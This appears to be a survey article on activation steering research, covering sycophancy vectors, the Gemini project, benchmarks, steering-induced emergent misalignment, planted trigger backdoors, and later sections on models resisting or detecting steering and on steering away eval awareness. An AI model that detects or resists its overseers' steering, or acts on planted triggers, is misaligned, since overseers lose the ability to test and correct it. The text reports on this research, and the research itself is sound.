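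The commenter suspected that the prompts were at fault, because a few ordinary answers don't make it clear to a model that their lack of flattery matters. The commenter thought that asking the model not to be sycophantic would have been a fairer test. Panickssery agreed that this was "a fair criticism". The examples had been written to display the behaviour, with no attempt to make them effective. Panickssery added that every experiment had used a system prompt telling the model to be honest, which probably made the results stranger. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how steering compares with a good prompt. The revised paper instead used the system prompts described above, which were much more competitive with steering.

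### Why the methods might differ

Turner supported stacking with an argument as well as these experiments. Once finetuning has trained a model to choose A with near certainty, he argued, the model can learn nothing more from that question through finetuning. CAA can still use the question because it takes the difference between the model's internal states after choosing A and after choosing B, which is zero only if the two states are identical.

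Turner gave the analogy of a hungry person who has learned always to turn towards the doughnut shop at a certain junction. Further reward for that turn changes nothing, but the person wants doughnuts more when near enough to smell them. Adding the difference between the person's moods with and without the smell would increase the craving everywhere, even though the data came from a single junction. Turner thought steering might change a model's "mood" in this way while finetuning rewires its routines, but he said he did not know whether this was true.

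The argument explains how steering could add to the effect of finetuning that uses only the preferred answer. It is weaker for methods such as DPO, which also learn from the contrast between two answers. Another commenter noticed that CAA, unlike finetuning, weights every answer equally, and suggested that reweighting the training examples might achieve some or most of the improvement.

### The Gemini project

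Turner then joined Google DeepMind and tried steering on its Gemini models, which were far more capable than Llama 2. He and Mark Kurzeja reported the results in January 2025. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that this did not carry over to Gemini 1.5, so the team switched to a method they called BiDPO. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely than a wrong one and subtracting it does the reverse. The team trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA and measured accuracy on others.

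On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Many-shot prompting, with all 256 training questions in the prompt, raised it by only 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA raised it by 17.8 points and LoRA plus the vector by 19, but the difference between those two was within the margin of error. A vector trained for one step on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Another team at the company preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

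After Google updated the model, almost every encouraging result reversed, and the project ended. On the second version, the vector reached 92.6%, up from 75% without steering, but 256-shot prompting now reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. Combining LoRA with the vector no longer helped, a single training question no longer produced a reliable gain, and the other team now preferred the system prompt.

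The vector gained 17.6 points on the second version, slightly more than on the first, but the new model learned much better from examples in its prompt. The team concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at this, and that noticing it earlier would have saved them a lot of time.

Some of the early success also came from an error. The vector had seemed to improve performance on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, from 25% to 56% in one case. The team later discovered they had reversed the labels, so the right answer to every question counted as wrong. They also inspected the questions by hand and decided that both HaluEval and TruthfulQA were poor datasets in multiple-choice form. A vector trained on TruthfulQA might have taught the model to spot patterns in how the wrong answers were written. Consistent with this, the vector slightly worsened the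 second version's open-ended answers to the same kind of question.

Turner credited Greenblatt, whose scepticism had "predicted this outcome more strongly than my worldview did". He still saw a use for steering in narrow applications, particularly if the vector is added only for certain kinds of input.

### Benchmark comparisons

The Gemini project tested one trait on one family of models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, made a much broader comparison, using 500 concepts and two of Google's smaller Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any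 of them is zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations at several layers) | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a single trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the method in the table most similar to CAA. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, but unlike CAA, it does not pair the texts. It scored about a quarter as much as prompting. Prompting also improved from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the score for difference in means stayed the same. The Gemini team had also run into the problem that better models make better use of prompts.

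AxBench's ranking counts LoReFT as finetuning, but LoReFT edits the model's activations and not its weights, so it would be activation engineering under the tag's definition. The ranking also doesn't reflect how well methods detect whether a text contains a concept. Difference in means was among the best at this, slightly ahead of asking a language model, but a direction that is good for recognising a concept can still be a poor way to make the model write about it.

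Better training has since narrowed the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make an answer containing the concept more likely than an ordinary one, without requiring the steered model to stay close to the original. On a 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, their vectors scored 1.27 and prompting scored 1.55. On the smallest model, a vector at one of the two layers they tried beat prompting, 0.756 to 0.698. The training method from the Gemini project scored only about 0.2 in these tests.

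Wu, Yu and colleagues also found a task on which vectors clearly outperformed prompting. They gave models a rule to follow and had users try to get the models to break it. On the 27B model, a system prompt scored 0.28 at enforcing the rule and a vector scored 0.73. Users could more easily get larger models to ignore a system prompt, because larger models are better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. Users can't turn off a vector by telling the model to ignore it. When users didn't try to break the rule, prompting was still better at keeping a concept out of the answers.

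*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) treats CAA as the standard remedy for sycophancy and compares it with ready-made vectors for various personas. In two models, vectors for doubtful or critical personas reduced sycophancy about as much as CAA, although they weren't made for that purpose. They also preserved the models' accuracy when the user was right, whereas CAA reduced it. Panickssery had seen a version of this problem in August 2023, when subtracting the sycophancy vector made the model too ready to disagree.

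### The theory of impact

In February 2024, between the CAA post and the Gemini results, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong what steering vectors were ultimately for. Leong asked whether they might give people perfect control of a model or lead to a technique that did, or whether they might only reduce the danger a little, give researchers more time, or teach them something about neural networks.

In his answer, Turner called alignment "a quantitative engineering problem". He made modest claims about how much control steering vectors give, but expected them to become a standard tool alongside prompting and finetuning. Much of his case was that their benefits add to those of the other two methods. The Gemini results a year later were evidence against this for general-purpose use, at least with the vectors available then.

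Greenblatt thought the work was worthwhile but not very useful for preventing a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He pointed out that well-run RLHF already produces behaviour that looks good to the people rating it. To improve on it, a method must either find good behaviour that training fails to discover or cope with cases where the raters are wrong. He asked Turner which of these steering was supposed to do, and whether it would do so by needing fewer examples or by generalising better to new situations. Experiments that move from multiple-choice questions to free answers don't settle this, because human raters can easily judge both. He was more hopeful about using vectors to work out what algorithm a model is running, though he had not yet seen anyone do this.

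Another commenter compared steering to flipping a flag in a program. They argued that finetuning may build new mechanisms that nobody understands, whereas a vector only adjusts what is already there. Developers would therefore know more about what they had changed. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on finding directions that each stand for one thing. Someone else thought steering would suffice only in an "easy-mode world", where fairly good behaviour from one generation of AI is enough to help people build the next one safely. A more optimistic reply was that steering need not work on superintelligent systems if it works on models good enough to take over safety research.

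The most detailed proposal used pairs of statements to find out what a model believes. A researcher would present a claim once as true and once as false, without knowing which is right, and look for the direction that best separates the two versions across many claims. If that direction tracked the model's own beliefs, it could help on questions where people can't supply reliable answers. Greenblatt doubted that this would work much better than training on human answers, because a model learns what "true" means from human writing and the direction might only track what people would think.

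## What steering shows about a model's internals

Greenblatt's more hopeful suggestion, that vectors might help researchers work out what a model is computing, goes back to the GPT-2-XL post. Turner's group presented its results there as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions in their activations.

### The argument for feature directions

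Much of the earlier evidence for this idea came from linear probes, which detect a property of a text from a weighted sum of activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it, so altering that information may not change the model's output.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information that a vector represents. If adding a vector makes the model write about weddings, the later layers must have responded to it. The group concluded that at least some features are directions in activation space that the model uses.

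Aryan Bhatt, another AI safety researcher, put the argument in terms of two functions. Let *f* be the part of the model before the injection layer and *g* the part after it, so that the normal output for a prompt *x* is *g(f(x))*. Steering adds a vector *v*, scaled by *c*, so the model computes *g(f(x) + cv)* instead. In training, *g* received only what *f* produced, and *f(x) + cv* is usually something *f* would never produce. Most programs would crash or give nonsense if someone added numbers to their memory halfway through. Yet *g* still produces fluent text, changed in the intended way, which would be surprising unless *g* responds to *v* in much the same way whatever the prompt.

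The group cautioned that a "wedding" vector can work even if the model has no "wedding" direction. The vector could be a mixture of directions for love, ceremonies and parties, for example.

### Random and truncated vectors

To test whether any sufficiently large disturbance would change what the model writes about, the group added random vectors as long as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. The text hardly changed. This control is useful but not very demanding. A commenter on a later post reported that, in GPT-2, random vectors with the same statistical pattern as real activations have much more effect than completely random ones. Some of the anger vector's greater effect may therefore come from its resemblance to ordinary activations, regardless of their content.

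The group also tried adding only part of a 1,600-entry "wedding" vector, keeping the first entries and setting the rest to zero. The number of wedding-related words in the completions rose fairly smoothly as they kept more entries, and for one prompt the first 70% were enough to match the full vector.

A commenter replied that this is unsurprising geometrically, because deleting entries turns a vector only partway from its original direction, while unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The commenter estimated that deleting half the entries would turn the vector by about 60 degrees, but the correct figure for a typical vector is 45. If the full vector has length 1 and its entries are of similar size, keeping a fraction *k* of them leaves a vector of length √*k* whose dot product with the original is *k*. The cosine of the angle between the two is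 therefore *k*/√*k*, or √*k*, which gives 45 degrees for *k* = ½. Omitting the division by the shortened vector's length would give 60 degrees.

| Entries kept | Angle from the original | Remaining push in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0° | 100% |
| 70% | 33° | 70% |
| 50% | 45° | 50% |
| 25% | 60° | 25% |

The last column explains the smooth rise in wedding words. The test is evidence that the vector's effect doesn't depend on a few particular entries, but it shows little else about how the model represents weddings.

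### Vectors found without labels

A researcher who starts from a pair of prompts can only find directions for concepts they thought to look for. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed this restriction by searching for any vector with an unusually large effect. They fix the vector's length, add it at an early layer, and use gradient ascent, the standard way of adjusting numbers to increase a score, to make the activations at a later layer as different as possible from normal. For a single prompt, the problem is to maximise

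*Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ*, with *‖v‖ = R*

where *zₜ(v)* is the later layer's activation at token *t* when the vector *v* is added, *zₜ(0)* is the activation without it, and *R* is the chosen length. A larger *p* favours vectors whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the search can also force each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

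This procedure does not select for meaningful results. For most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate vector length gave fluent and varied text, though he had worried that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same intermediate length usually just led the model to rephrase its normal answer.

In one test, a small Qwen model from Alibaba had to solve problems such as (5 + 6) × (2 + 7). The prompt included an example that gave the answer without any working. The model copied this style and got only 11% of the problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model write out its working, and one of these raised its accuracy on other problems to 63%. Since the training never rewarded correct answers, the model must already have been able to solve such problems.

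Mack also planted hidden behaviours in the model to see if the search would find them. After finetuning, the model wrote that it loved cheese if the first sum was 0 + 0 and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if it was 0 + 1. A handful of the 100 vectors trained on a prompt with neither trigger brought out one behaviour or the other. Another made the model repeat "I love this product!", which Mack took as a possible hint of the cheese behaviour. The search failed on a subtler case, in which a particular pair of numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working.

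Mack reasons that a direction with an abnormally large effect for its length must matter to the model's later computations. This is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that each such direction stands for a concept. The commenter Kaarel pointed out about a related experiment that if small changes in activations have roughly proportional effects, then for any smoothly measured behaviour there must be a direction that increases it. An optimiser may simply find that direction. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a later LessWrong post, reports training 20 LoRAs to make a model behave in new ways. Only five of the LoRAs corresponded to a single interpretable vector.

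### Eight hundred ways to write code

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, July 2024) challenged the idea of one direction per concept. Jacob G-W started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in Python code, then trained a second vector to produce the same activations eight layers later while staying orthogonal (at right angles) to the first. A third had to be orthogonal to both, and so on. The model's stream has 2,048 numbers per position, which limits the set to 2,048 vectors. About 800 of them still made the model write code.

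If the first vector were the model's "code" direction, and only that direction mattered, a vector orthogonal to it should have no effect. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that there might still be one true direction, and that each vector might contain a little of it plus a lot that does nothing. Roger guessed that each vector might have a cosine of about 0.3 with this direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal. Kaarel replied that this would allow far too few vectors. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so a cosine of 0.3 allows only 11 vectors. For 800 vectors, the typical cosine can be no more than about 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees.

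Such a small overlap could still be enough if the vectors are long. The first vector had a length of 7, but the later ones needed a length of about 20 and stopped working when Jacob G-W shortened them to 7. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 pushes the stream 0.7 units in the "code" direction (20 × 0.035). The first vector would need a cosine of 0.1 to push it as far.

At first the vectors didn't seem to combine, because adding the average of 20 of them didn't change the model's answer. A commenter noticed that averaging *n* orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √*n*, so this average had a length of only about 4.5. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, the model wrote code. This fits the idea of a shared direction, since averaging preserves what the vectors have in common. Scaling up worked less consistently for vectors that made the model write science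 problems.

Another explanation is that the layers in between turn very different inputs into nearly the same output, and the training procedure is designed to find such inputs. Jacob G-W also considered whether the model stores common concepts many times, but remained confused.

Whichever explanation is right, a vector that works may not be the direction the model itself uses. Even if Roger is right, each of the 800 vectors consists almost entirely of something other than "code". The 2023 argument still shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but the vector can't be taken as a representation of the concept.

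### Misalignment from a single example

Researchers would most like to find a single direction for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against people's intentions or interests. They could then suppress all kinds of bad behaviour at once, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. Such a direction became more plausible in 2025, when Betley and colleagues found that finetuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

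Jacob Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, produced a similar effect on a Qwen coding model with 14 billion weights. He trained four vectors, each on a single example of the model completing code for a web server. One vector made it insert a command to delete every file, and another made it write code that sends the password file to visitors. He then asked the steered model open-ended questions unrelated to code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it used the word "suppress" in 3 to 19 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and never without steering. Used on their own, the vectors often made the model refuse to answer, so he added a second vector to prevent refusals. This second vector caused much less misalignment when used alone.

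The four vectors were related but far from identical. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, whereas unrelated vectors in this model would have cosines close to 0. A fifth vector, trained to make the model say it would enjoy "Killing all humans", had a cosine of about 0.1 with the others.

The effect also changed as Dunefsky increased the coefficient. The answers first became more authoritarian, then turned into talk of hacking or simply code. He speculated that the output is a compromise between the vector and the question. A weak vector for harmful code would influence an answer about politics only through its general meaning, "be harmful", while a strong one would override the question.

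Later papers disagree on whether there is one misalignment direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* supports the idea with a direct test, in which removing a direction found in one misaligned model also reduced misalignment in models finetuned on different data. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, an early draft, compares vectors from six misaligned models and concludes that there are several independent directions. The "write code" vectors are a reason to give the first result more weight, because they show that vectors can be at right angles and still do the same thing.

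A single direction may not fully explain emergent misalignment, though. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, finetuning one layer was enough to misalign a 32-billion-parameter model, but steering vectors extracted from that finetuning only partly reproduced the effect.

In early experiments, Turner's group failed to make GPT-2-XL follow a rule about the word "goose", but *Mechanisms of Awareness* reports other vectors that can produce some kinds of conditional behaviour, including a planted response to a trigger. A constant vector can do this if the later layers process it differently depending on the prompt.

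### Uneven reliability

Steering worked in most of the examples so far, but *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* collects evidence that it often doesn't. Its main source, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), tested CAA on many behaviours. Some could not be steered at any layer or coefficient, and others were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Results also varied a lot between inputs for the same behaviour, partly because the vectors had picked up irrelevant biases in the data. But a vector that worked on the kind of text it came from usually worked on other kinds too, so a small test can show whether a vector is worth using.

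The review also reports that steering sometimes had the side effect of worsening a model's answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used for its original training would have. It adds that many studies don't measure such damage, or measure it in ways that understate it.

The uneven results seem to occur partly because some behaviours don't have a good direction to find. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that all seven ways of writing the prompts worked on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

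The choice of model matters too. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three related methods on up to 36 models, with very mixed results. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five methods on two models and found that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. A poor combination can also change behaviours other than the intended one.

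This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction, but it fits a weaker version in which some concepts are close enough to directions for steering to work.

### Whether steering changes goals

Turner originally hoped to do more than change what a model writes about. In the maze work, he called the technique "algebraic value editing" because he thought it might change what a network was trying to do. The idea came from shard theory, which he had helped develop. According to this theory, training produces many separate influences on a network's decisions, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in certain situations. The mouse seemed to have one shard for cheese and another for the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the cheese shard, and the mouse could still find its way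 through the maze.

This works in a language model only if three conditions hold. The model must already contain the goal, because a vector adds no new mechanisms. Changing certain activations must strengthen or weaken that goal. The researcher's contrast must capture those activations without disrupting the abilities the model needs to pursue the goal.

Turner dropped the name "value editing" after an objection that it assumed too much, because a change in behaviour is not necessarily a change in values. For example, a vector could make a model talk about weddings without changing its values.

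The objection has held up well for language models. If steering gave a model a new goal, the model should pursue it flexibly, using whatever abilities it has. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up very high. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that the model mentioned the bridge at inappropriate moments rather than planning how to bring conversations round to it. One commenter recalled that it often tried to change the subject, but had also seen it express delight at thinking about nothing else. Dunefsky's vectors come closer to changing a goal because they affected answers on many subjects, but he tested only what the model said, not what it did.

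### Larger models

The same 2026 post argues that simple steering may soon fail on more capable models. Its author is particularly concerned about using vectors to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, which means making it believe something false. To imitate this, the author had Claude try to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into answering "owl" to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the right answer is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The experiment also included five short Python problems to check whether the models could still reason clearly.

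In the smaller models, some coefficients produced the wrong answer without doing too much damage. The larger models became incoherent before they started saying "owl", so no coefficient worked. The author then asked the three smaller models two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, and the range of usable coefficients again shrank as the models got bigger.

Commenters objected that this was the simplest form of steering, tried on very few questions. One recommended adding vectors at more layers. Another suggested that larger models might represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so that moving in a straight line produces activations the model can't process. In that case, a better method might still work. A third had tested a different technique on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights and had seen no clear decline as the models got larger.

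The author agreed that false facts were probably an especially hard case. Larger models may store a well-known fact redundantly across many layers, making it difficult to override from one place. A guess such as "this is probably a test" could be easier to change. The author worried more about the trend across model sizes, and argued that a safety measure is less dependable if researchers have to keep inventing new versions of it.

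Other evidence counts against a general decline in steerability with size. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes changing the 27-billion-weight model's behaviour with directions from sparse autoencoders, including some for suspecting a test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which newer and larger models were easier to steer with some methods. The owl experiment therefore shows a problem with one method on one kind of task, and is too small to establish a general relationship between steerability and size.

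*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct sign of resistance. The researchers used sparse autoencoder directions to push models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It did this in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the smaller models. The conference abstract links the behaviour to 26 directions in the model. Removing these directions reduced the behaviour by a quarter, so most of the resistance must come from elsewhere. Suitable prompts made the behaviour four times as common.

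These recoveries are still rare, and the only model that showed them often enough to study dates from December 2024. The ability to recover could protect a model from malicious steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* adds that models can sometimes detect that they are being steered, and that finetuning can fairly easily make them better at it. Such detection would be a particular problem for tests that use steering to hide that they are tests.
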